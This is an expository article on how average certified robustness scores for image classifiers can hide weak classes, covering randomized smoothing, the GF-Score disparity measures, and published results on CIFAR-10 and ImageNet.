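# Differences between classes in certified adversarial robustness

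## Certified robustness and what an average leaves out

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label, or class, from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade that changing the pixels of a correctly labelled picture by amounts too small for a person to notice can usually make the network give a wrong label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. A classifier is robust to the extent that its labels stay the same under perturbations of a limited size, and its robustness is certified where a proof, not just a test, shows that they will.

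Researchers usually report robustness as one percentage for a whole test set of images. That figure is an average over classes, so in principle it can be high even when some classes have almost no protection. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) found substantial differences between classes in published models, which the average scores did not show.

### Attacks and certificates

The main measure of a perturbation's size here is its Euclidean length, written L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the example of a perturbation of length 1.0, which could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Many published results instead use L∞, the largest change to any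 single value. The two measures are not interchangeable. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 8/255, a common L∞ limit, gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

The ideal measure of robustness is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can compute this share exactly for large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is computationally intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for a perturbation that changes the label, and report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. Because an attack can miss perturbations that change the label, robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true share, and a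 better attack can only lower it.

The standard attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four searches in turn, each on the images that withstood the earlier ones. Two follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, and adjust their step size as they go. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class. The last, Square Attack, needs no access to the network's internals. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and in almost every case measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, by more than 10% for 13 of them.

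Even AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 random restarts lowered it to 7.40%.

Croce and colleagues also run the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks classifiers by robust accuracy on a few standard sets of pictures. Two of these sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur throughout the literature on class differences. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the test set contains exactly 1,000 pictures of each class, and no picture belongs to two classes. ImageNet, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, is far larger. Its usual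 version has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation pictures, 50 for each class. Researchers test on these because the labels of the official test pictures are not public (*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, 2026).

The top of the CIFAR-10 table illustrates the upper-bound problem. RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, but at 73.10% under an attack that researchers adapted to its design. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust classifiers with ordinary ones, uses the AutoAttack figure and names MeanSparse the most robust model. Ranked by accuracy under the strongest known attack, MeanSparse comes second, behind a model at 73.71%.

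Nearly all the models on the leaderboard owe their scores to adversarial training, in which a program attacks the current network, collects perturbed pictures that fool it, and adjusts the network to label those pictures correctly. An ordinary network on the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly (its clean accuracy) but has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Across the 98 adversarially trained models on the same track, Bunzel finds a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The mean for these models is 87.49%, which is 7.59 percentage points below what ordinary networks of the same or a similar design achieve.

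A certificate is a mathematical guarantee, for one picture, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the label. Adversarial training alone does not provide this guarantee. A method may fail to certify a picture because a damaging perturbation exists or because the method is too crude to rule one out, so the share of pictures it certifies as correct is a lower bound on robustness. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes attacks and certificates as approaching the same quantity from two sides.

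Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 350 of 1,000 test pictures, and a certificate for the same classifier and perturbation limit covers 500. The classifier's true robust accuracy is then between 50%, the certified lower bound, and 65%, with 150 pictures unresolved. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their ranking because these lower bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification.

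### Randomized smoothing

Exact certification of a large neural network takes too long, and faster methods tend to give bounds too loose to be useful. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier built from the network. Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee that most later work uses, although they did not invent the method.

The procedure takes a picture and any network, called the base classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, known as the noise level, to every pixel value and has the network label the noisy copy. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. This whole voting procedure is the smoothed classifier. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier on its own.

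Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the leading label, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the result of the vote stays the same under every perturbation whose L2 length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. R, the certified radius of the picture, grows with the noise level and with the winning label's lead.

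In practice the procedure does not estimate pB at all. It makes the worst assumption, that every vote not cast for the leader went to a single rival, and sets pB = 1 − pA. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) equals −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5, an image whose top label gets 0.9 of the vote has a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the top label gets only 0.6, the radius is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13. This simplified formula can understate the radius. If the top label gets 0.6 and the runner-up only 0.1, the full formula gives 0.38, three times as much.

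Perturbing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof uses only pA, the share of the original cloud to which the network gives the leading label, so it must cover the worst case, the network with that share whose leading label would lose the most votes from the shift. That network divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Under it, a perturbation of length d lowers the leader's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. In the first example above, a perturbation of length 0.3 could lower the share from 0.90 to 0.75 at worst. The leader keeps its majority as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the radius. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the vote shares alone can never justify a larger radius.

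A picture's true vote share can only be estimated from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues therefore drew 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit for pA, and put this limit into the formula. The chance of certifying too large a radius for a given picture is at most 0.1%. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the leading label, the limit is about 0.897, and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. If the limit is below one half, the procedure abstains and, as Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) note in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, certifies no radius. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times the noise level.

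Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. An abstention counts as a failure. Using the best noise level for each radius, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. Clean accuracy in the same experiments was 67% at a noise level of 0.25, 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00. Later methods have improved on these results. For example, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification almost ten times as fast. The standard procedure is slow. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor to certify all 50,000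 ImageNet validation pictures.

### What an average allows

Certified accuracy is an average over test images. When every class has the same number of test images, as in CIFAR-10, it is also the average of the class scores. Two ten-class models could both have a certified accuracy of 60%, one by scoring 60% in every class and the other by scoring 72.5% in eight classes and 10% in the other two. They would rank equally by average, but the second would be of little use to anyone who depends on one of its two weak classes. Telling the models apart requires the class profile, which lists the score for each class, or at least the score of the worst class.

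Such a gap can arise even when clean accuracy is perfect. Suppose σ is again 0.5 and the required radius is 0.5, so a picture needs a vote share of at least 0.84 to be certified. If every cat picture gets the right label with a share of 0.6 and every truck picture with 0.9, the smoothed classifier makes no mistakes on either class, but its certified accuracy is 100% for trucks and 0% for cats.

How far the worst class can fall for a given average is a matter of simple algebra. Take K classes of equal size and an average score a, written as a fraction. The class scores add up to Ka. None of them can exceed 1, so the other K − 1 classes account for at most K − 1 of that total, and the worst class must have at least Ka − (K − 1). A score cannot be negative either. The lowest possible score for the worst class is therefore

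max(0, Ka − (K − 1)).

If certified accuracy averages 90% across ten classes, the lower bound for the worst class is 10 × 0.9 − 9 = 0, so nine classes can be at 100% while the tenth has no certified protection. An average of 95% guarantees the worst class at least 50%. With 1,000 classes, the average must exceed 99.9% to rule out a class at zero.

Published averages are far below such levels. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, at 73.71%, could score zero in two of the ten classes, and a model with a certified accuracy of 49% on a balanced ImageNet test could score zero in 510 of the 1,000 classes. These counts are the maximum each average allows and don't measure how likely such results are. When classes differ in size, an average can most easily hide failure in the rare ones. A class that makes up a share w of the test pictures can score zero under any average up to 1 − w. If pedestrians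 appear in 2% of the pictures, a model can fail on all of them and still average 98%.

Breaking the average down by class takes no new theory, since every certificate applies to one picture and every test picture has a label. Shah and colleagues note the same about smoothing. But each class needs enough test pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet pictures, so at least half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had none. The example ImageNet evaluation that Croce and colleagues supply with their software uses 5,000 pictures, or about five per class.

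### Classes and protected groups

Papers on this subject often call a classifier "fair" if its scores are similar across classes. Croce and colleagues, for instance, use "fairness" for differences in performance between subgroups such as classes. This can be confused with fairness between protected groups, which are sets of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A class is a label that the classifier predicts, and a low score for a class such as "cat" in CIFAR-10 doesn't discriminate against anyone.

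Protected groups usually cut across classes, so equal scores for each class are not evidence that the groups are treated equally. For example, a medical classifier that sorts pictures of skin into "benign" and "malignant" could have a certified accuracy of 70% in both classes. If a fifth of the patients in each class have dark skin, that 70% could be an average of 80% for light skin and 30% for dark skin. An average can be broken down by group just as it can by class, but only if the test set records group membership.

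A gap between classes is sometimes also a gap between kinds of people. Krizhevsky's list of labels for CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, includes "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". More often, a weak class matters because of the consequences of misclassifying it. A driving system that an attacker can easily stop from detecting pedestrians is dangerous regardless of who the pedestrians are.

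## The case for scoring every class separately

Shah and colleagues conclude that evaluators should score every class and judge a model by all the class scores, including the lowest, because an average can hide a class with almost no protection. They point out that most earlier work on class gaps changes how a network learns, which doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model. With their framework, the GF-Score (short for GREAT-Fairness Score), the auditor needs only the model's outputs on labelled pictures and doesn't have to run any attacks.

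### The GREAT Score

The framework builds on *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which estimates how far, on average, an attacker must change a picture before the classifier gets it wrong. For each picture, this distance is zero if the classifier already mislabels it, and otherwise the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The exact distance is again infeasible to compute for large networks, so Li and colleagues replace it with a number calculated from the network's confidences, which are values between 0 and 1, one for each class.

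For a picture x whose true class is y, the local score is

g(x) = √(π/2) × max(f_y(x) − highest other confidence, 0),

where f_y(x) is the network's confidence in the true class. The constant √(π/2) is about 1.253. If the network gives the true class a confidence of 0.9 and the closest rival 0.3, the margin is 0.6 and the local score is 0.75. If the rival comes out ahead, the network has mislabelled the picture and the score is 0. A margin can't exceed 1, so no picture, class or model can score above 1.253. The GREAT Score of a model is the average of its local scores over a sample of pictures. Unlike certified accuracy, it is not a percentage of pictures that pass at some fixed radius. It is meant as an average distance.

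Li and colleagues wanted to estimate robustness over all pictures of a kind, not only those in a particular test set, so they drew their sample from a generative model, a program that produces new pictures resembling the ones it learned from. For CIFAR-10 they used 500 generated pictures.

A network's raw outputs can be of any size, so a final step converts them into confidences. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used the sigmoid function, which maps each output separately to a value between 0 and 1, so the ten confidences need not add up to 1. For ImageNet they used softmax, which makes all 1,000 confidences add up to 1, because the score breaks down under the sigmoid with so many classes. Scores for the two datasets are therefore not on a common scale. In a two-class problem, for example, raw outputs of 2 and 1 give a margin of 0.15 under the sigmoid and 0.46 under softmax.

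Li and colleagues also claim that each local score is a certified radius and that the average is a certified lower bound on the true average distance. They start from the known result that if the margin can shrink by at most L for each unit of perturbation, no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by L can change the label. L is hard to compute for a large network, so they use a constant from a theorem about Gaussian noise. According to this theorem, if a function takes values between 0 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of distance. The generative model makes every picture from Gaussian random numbers, and Li and colleagues apply the theorem to the average margin over those pictures. Dividing by √(2/π) is the same as multiplying by about 1.253, the constant in the formula. It is doubtful whether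 a theorem about an average can certify single pictures, but Shah and colleagues accept the claim and extend it to classes.

Li and colleagues also offer some experimental support. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, on 20 generated pictures. Every perturbation it found was at least as large as the picture's local score. A true lower bound would pass this test, but so would any small enough number. They also ranked 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by GREAT Score and compared this with the ranking by robust accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.66, where 1 means the orders are identical and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. It rose to 0.90 after they used attack results to tune the temperature, a number that rescales a model's outputs before they are converted to confidences.

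The method's great advantage is speed, because it runs each picture through the network only once. For one of the largest networks, Li and colleagues measured 0.038 seconds per picture, compared with 60.9 seconds for AutoAttack. At those rates, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take about six minutes instead of a week.

Since the calculation uses only confidences, it also works on commercial services whose networks an auditor cannot inspect. Li and colleagues tried it on six online services that classify faces as male or female, with 500 generated faces for each of four groups: old, young, with eyeglasses and without. All six scored lower on faces with glasses. The widest gap was at BetaFace, which scored 0.783 overall, 0.547 for faces with glasses and 0.973 for faces without. They checked the result for another service, DeepFace, with Square Attack. DeepFace's accuracy under attack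 was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without, so the group with the lower score was also less accurately classified under attack. The GF-Score applies the same idea to classes instead of groups of people.

### Splitting the score by class

Shah and colleagues sort the pictures by their true label and average the local scores within each class. If class k has n_k pictures, its score is

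Ω_k = (1/n_k) × (sum of g(x) over the pictures of class k).

With N pictures in K classes, the overall score is the weighted average of the class scores:

Ω = (n_1/N)Ω_1 + (n_2/N)Ω_2 + … + (n_K/N)Ω_K.

Multiplying each class's score by the number of pictures in the class, adding the results and dividing by the total number of pictures gives the overall average. This follows from the definition of an average. Shah and colleagues list among their findings that the recombined score matched the original with zero numerical error for all 22 models they tested, but the match would hold for any set of numbers, whether or not they had anything to do with robustness. The check can catch a programming mistake, such as counting a picture twice, and Shah and colleagues also use it for that.

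If every local score is a true lower bound for its picture, then the class score is a true lower bound on the average distance for that class. But because the class score is an average, it can hide weak pictures, just as an overall score can hide weak classes. A class could score 0.3 because every picture in it scores 0.3, or because half of them score 0.6 and the network mislabels the rest, which score 0.

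Shah and colleagues mention both the standard test sets and generated pictures in describing their method, but their class profiles probably describe the official test pictures. In an appendix, Li and colleagues give GREAT Scores for 500 pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set, and the overall scores that Shah and colleagues report are within about 0.01 of these for all 17 models. The scores for generated pictures are mostly higher. For the model ranked first by robust accuracy, for example, Shah and colleagues report 0.465, the same as the score for test pictures, while the generated pictures gave 0.507.

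### Four measures of disparity

A profile of 1,000 numbers is much harder to read than a profile of ten, and neither gives an obvious way to rank models. Shah and colleagues therefore reduce each profile to four summary figures, using ideas from economics and the study of fairness. The following profile is for Engstrom2019, a CIFAR-10 model from a software package for training robust networks.

| Class | Score |
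|---|---|
| airplane | 0.115 |
| automobile | 0.232 |
| bird | 0.092 |
| cat | 0.038 |
| deer | 0.077 |
| dog | 0.024 |
| frog | 0.102 |
| horse | 0.168 |
| ship | 0.158 |
| truck | 0.258 |

The mean of these ten scores is 0.126. Only four classes are above it, and the truck score is more than ten times the dog score.

The simplest measure is the range, which Shah and colleagues call the Robustness Disparity Index:

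RDI = highest class score − lowest class score.

For Engstrom2019 the range is 0.258 − 0.024 = 0.234, almost twice the mean. The range is 0 when all classes have the same score, and it can't exceed 1.253, the ceiling for any single score. It depends only on the two extremes, so the other eight classes could all be close to the truck score or all close to the dog score without changing it.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes every class into account. Shah and colleagues call their version the Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient:

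NRGC = (sum of |Ω_i − Ω_j| over all i and j) / (2K² × mean class score).

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two classes' scores, divided by the mean score. The ten classes of Engstrom2019 form 45 pairs, whose differences add up to 4.13. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 8.26, and divides by 2 × 100 × 0.1264 = 25.28, giving 0.327. A value of 0 means that all classes have the same score. With ten classes the maximum is 0.9, which occurs when one class has a positive score and the other nine score zero.

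Doubling every class score doubles the range but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, because the coefficient is relative to the mean. One model can therefore be more equal than another by one measure and less equal by the other.

The worst-class score is the lowest number in the profile:

WCR = lowest class score.

For Engstrom2019, the lowest class score is 0.024, for dogs. Shah and colleagues connect this measure with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the position of the worst-off. The parallel is loose, since a class of pictures has no interests, but the measure also has a practical justification. If an application needs a certain level of protection for every class, the lowest score determines whether the model is acceptable. Shah and colleagues propose that a model should pass only if its worst-class score reaches a threshold that suits the application.

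The last measure, the Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score, subtracts a penalty for disparity from the mean:

FP-GREAT = mean class score − λ × RDI.

Shah and colleagues model the penalized score on the United Nations' Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index, which reduces a country's average level of development to account for inequality. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, and they use 0.5 throughout. For Engstrom2019 the penalized score is 0.126 − 0.5 × 0.234 = 0.009, so the penalty removes more than nine-tenths of the score. The theory does not determine the right value of λ. The choice depends on how much average robustness an evaluator would give up for a smaller range, and evaluators could reasonably disagree about that.

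### Results for CIFAR-10

Shah and colleagues applied these measures to 22 models from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Li and colleagues had also used 22 models. The CIFAR-10 models come from the leaderboard's L2 track and were trained in various ways. Some learned from extra or synthetic images, for example, and one was trained with early stopping to avoid overfitting. All the disparity figures use the default temperature of 1, although the scores depend on this setting. Most models are named after the first author and year of the paper that introduced them.

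| Model | Mean | Range | Gini | Worst-class score | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_extra | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 (cat) | 0.366 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 (cat) | 0.271 |
| Gowal_extra | 0.480 | 0.348 | 0.138 | 0.288 (cat) | 0.306 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 (dog) | 0.009 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 (dog) | 0.049 |

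Scoring each class separately can change which model is preferable. Augustin2020 has a slightly higher mean score than Gowal_extra. But cats are the worst class for both models, and Gowal_extra's cat score is about a third higher. Gowal_extra is therefore the better choice for someone who needs protection for every class.

If an auditor required a score of at least 0.1, a threshold chosen here only for illustration, 16 of the 17 models would pass on their average score, but only nine on the score of their worst class.

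Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 models and dogs in the other four. In one of those four, cats and dogs tied to three decimal places, and in the other three cats came second to last, so cats scored poorly relative to other classes in every model. The cat score ranged from about a quarter to two-thirds of the model's average. The highest-scoring class varied more, with automobiles first in ten models, horses in five and trucks in two.

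Shah and colleagues infer that a class is weak because of its pictures, not the training method. They suggest that cats and dogs look alike, while vehicles are distinctive. The consistency of the cat results is good evidence that no single training recipe is to blame. But it is weaker evidence than 17 independent models would provide, because 11 of the models come from four papers, two of which share authors. All 17 are also robust models trained on the same dataset, so comparing them can't show whether cats would also be weak in networks not trained for robustness, or in another collection of pictures. And the five models in which horses come first don't fit a simple division between animals and vehicles.

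In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) examined ordinary networks, without adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two face datasets. They used "robustness bias" to mean that one part of a dataset, either a class or a group of people, lies much closer to the boundary between two labels than the rest, or much farther from it. For each part, they plotted the share of images that the network labels correctly and that lie farther than a distance τ from the boundary, for every value of τ. The area under this curve is the average distance to the boundary, with mislabelled images counted as zero, which is the same quantity that a GREAT Score for a class is meant to estimate.

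In one of the face datasets, where the task was to predict a person's age group, Nanda and colleagues found that the 40-to-60 class was less robust than the rest in every network and the 0-to-15 class was more robust. A pattern that holds across networks suggests a cause in the data, as Shah and colleagues argue for cats. But the relative robustness of the 15-to-25 and over-60 classes varied by network, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that both the data and the model contribute. This reading is more cautious than Shah and colleagues' and fits the CIFAR-10 profiles better, because the best class and the order of cats and dogs both vary from model to model.

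Nanda and colleagues combined per-class certificates with measures of disparity before Shah and colleagues, who claim to be the first to do so. Nanda and colleagues used certificates from randomized smoothing and compared the results with those of two attacks. On CIFAR-10 and the face collections, smoothing and the attacks agreed at least 75% of the time on whether a class or group was more or less robust than the rest. On CIFAR-100 they agreed somewhat more than half the time, which is little better than chance. Nanda and colleagues warn against relying too much on this comparison, since smoothing certifies a modified classifier and the attacks test the original one. Even so, an auditor can't assume that two methods will identify the same weak classes.

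Shah and colleagues add a quick way to produce a profile for any published model, along with measures for comparing the profiles. One of these measures, the range, is a poor guide on its own to which model someone should use. Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the fairest of the 17 models because it has the smallest range, and Augustin2020 the most disparate because it has the largest. But the best class of Wu2020 scores 0.158, below the worst class of Augustin2020 at 0.218. If the scores are comparable between models, every class is better protected in Augustin2020. Augustin2020 is also more equal by the Gini coefficient, at 0.142 compared with 0.194 for Wu2020.

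The penalized score partly corrects for this, since it starts from the mean. Under the penalty, Augustin2020 falls from second place to fifth, Wu2020 rises from 16th to 14th, and Engstrom2019 falls furthest of the three, from 13th to last. Shah and colleagues describe the shifts as substantial, but the top five models are the same and the leader doesn't change. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published scores, is 0.93. How far a model falls also depends on λ. Augustin2020 stays second while λ is below roughly 0.1 and drops to fifth once λ exceeds about 0.23.

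### Results for ImageNet

With 1,000 classes, the best and worst classes are much farther apart. RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues took five models from its L∞ ranking, even though the GREAT Score concerns L2 perturbations. Shah and colleagues did the same.

| Model | Mean | Range | Gini | Worst-class score | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman_WRN50-2 | 0.545 | 1.231 | 0.299 | 0.009 | −0.070 |
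| Salman_R50 | 0.444 | 1.198 | 0.350 | 0.003 | −0.155 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.446 | 1.196 | 0.361 | 0.003 | −0.152 |
| Wong2020 | 0.360 | 1.148 | 0.388 | 0.000 | −0.214 |
| Salman_R18 | 0.280 | 1.126 | 0.454 | 0.000 | −0.283 |

(The Engstrom2019 in this table is a different network from the CIFAR-10 model of the same name.)

Wong2020 and Salman_R18 both have a worst-class score of 0.000. Shah and colleagues consider this the clearest case of an average hiding a failure, since Wong2020 has a mean of 0.360 even though at least one of its classes has no protection. The other three models hardly do better, with worst-class scores of 0.009 or less.

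A class score can round to 0.000 only if the network mislabels nearly all the pictures in the class or gets them right by a tiny margin. A class this weak mostly fails even without an attack. The finding still matters to users, who need the class to work, but measuring clean accuracy for each class would probably have revealed the problem too.

The same class has the lowest score in three of the five models. Shah and colleagues identify it as "viaduct", but its code belongs to "velvet" in ImageNet's official list of classes, *browse synsets*. The class with the highest score in all five models is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, which they identify as "cattail". These errors don't affect the scores, but they would mislead anyone trying to explain them, because a viaduct is a large structure with a recognisable outline, while velvet is a fabric that can take any shape.

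In the ImageNet version of Engstrom2019, the worst class is "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. The official class list also contains "maillot, tank suit". When two classes mean practically the same thing, a network has no good way to choose between them, so its margin will be small or negative however well it resists attacks. A low class score can therefore come from a fault in the labels instead of a weakness in the network. An average over 1,000 classes would hide this, which is another reason to look at the profile. But an auditor has to look at a failing class's pictures and labels before drawing conclusions about the model.

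All five penalized scores are negative. With λ at 0.5, this happens whenever the range is more than twice the mean. The best model has a mean of 0.545, but its range of 1.231 gives a penalty of 0.616. A distance can't be negative, so the penalized score can only be used to rank these models, and it ranks them in the same order as the mean.

The range is not very informative here either. The lowest score is close to zero in every model, so the range nearly equals the highest score, which is close to the ceiling of 1.253. Shah and colleagues attribute the large ranges to the diversity of 1,000 classes. Having more classes would tend to widen the range even without that diversity, because it becomes more likely that at least one class does very well and another very badly. The change from sigmoid to softmax also alters the scale. Comparing ranges between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore can't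 establish that the ImageNet models treat classes less equally.

### The claim about robustness and disparity

Shah and colleagues' main claim, which goes beyond the case for publishing class profiles, is that models with a higher GREAT Score tend to have a larger range on both datasets. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest means have ranges between 0.319 and 0.435, while the five with the lowest have ranges between 0.111 and 0.234. On ImageNet, the model with the highest mean has the largest range, and the model with the lowest mean has the smallest.

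Shah and colleagues infer from this correlation that current methods of making networks more robust may also make the protection of classes less equal. Their argument for scoring every class doesn't depend on this inference, since a gap hidden by an average is worth knowing about whatever its cause. But if the inference is right, progress on the leaderboard could leave the weakest classes further behind the rest. They present their result as further evidence of a conflict that earlier researchers had observed in adversarial training.

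## The case that robust training widens the gap between classes

Adversarial training protects some classes much more than others, and the classes that gain the least protection tend to lose the most clean accuracy. Several research groups have concluded that the method itself makes networks treat classes less equally, even when every class has the same number of training images. Their studies compare networks before and after adversarial training, so they are better evidence of its effects than Shah and colleagues' comparison of finished models.

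### The first measurements

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, wrote down their questions and methods before running the main experiments, which left them less room to pick out convenient results. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had an average clean accuracy of 92.9%, and its worst class was about 9 percentage points lower. After adversarial training, the average clean accuracy was 78.9%, and the worst class was about 30 points lower. Under attack, the adversarially trained network averaged 48.8%, and its worst class, cats, was more than 30 points lower.

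Benz and colleagues then checked whether the pattern of strong and weak classes depends on the network, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two patterns match exactly. Ordinary networks of different designs scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, and changes to the training settings made even less difference. On ImageNet, five networks trained against L2 perturbations of up to 3.0 scored above 0.92. They infer that the pattern comes from the images, since some classes share more features than others, and that adversarial training enlarges it. But the weakest class also depends on the kind of disturbance, as cats did worst under adversarial attack and dogs did worst under most natural disturbances, such as frost.

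In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one network design on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with adversarial training at an L∞ limit of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient. The following accuracies, in percent, are calculated from their error rates.

| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
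|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 55.1 |
| automobile | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |
| bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 31.6 |
| cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 25.3 |
| dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 48.5 |
| horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 53.0 |
| ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 57.7 |

The gap in clean accuracy between automobiles and cats grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, although the error rate roughly tripled for both. Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. Their figures support this, since classes with higher error rates in the ordinary network tended to have larger increases in error, measured in points (rank correlation 0.88). Initial difficulty isn't a complete explanation, however, because deer and horses differ by only 0.9 points in the ordinary network but by almost 28 points in robust accuracy after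 adversarial training.

The ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0% in every class, so robust training widened the gap in robust accuracy from zero to 48.4 points. Zero is a poor baseline, because an attack that succeeds on every picture can't reveal differences between classes. Nanda and colleagues point out that classes with equal clean accuracy can lie at very different distances from the decision boundary, so the ordinary network may already have been more robust in some classes than in others against smaller perturbations. No class lost robust accuracy in this experiment, but clean accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for automobiles.

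Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a larger network, with L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, and on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.9% to 80.2% for the digit 8 and from 97.3% to 93.8% for the digit 1. Robust accuracy after adversarial training was 26.3% for the digit 8 and 61.2% for the digit 1.

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), Tian, Kuang and colleagues found gaps in robustness between classes on all six datasets they examined. On CIFAR-10, they ran five attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) on networks trained with each of four methods. Automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least robust in all 20 combinations of attack and training method.

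Tian and colleagues also report that the variance between classes on CIFAR-10 is 28 times as large under adversarial training as under ordinary training. That figure is misleading because it compares the clean accuracy of ordinary networks with the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones, which mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the attack. Comparing clean accuracy alone, using Xu and colleagues' figures, still gives a large increase of about 11 times.

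Two experiments by Tian and colleagues help explain why robust accuracy is low for cats. In the first, an attack made the network label 200 cat images as dogs. After they removed all dogs from the training set and retrained the network, 119 of those images withstood the attack. In the second, they replaced the backgrounds of the cat images in the test set with plain white. Robust accuracy for cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. A class's robustness therefore depends partly on the other classes in the dataset and on the image background.

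### Why the harder class can pay

Xu and colleagues split a class's robust error into two parts. Standard error is the share of images that the network mislabels without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the label. Cats have a standard error of 34.8% and a boundary error of 47.9%, for a robust error of 82.7%. Automobiles have a standard error of 6.1% and a boundary error of 28.2%, for a robust error of 34.3%. Standard error accounts for 28.7 of the 48.4 percentage points between the two classes, so more than half of the gap is present without any attack.

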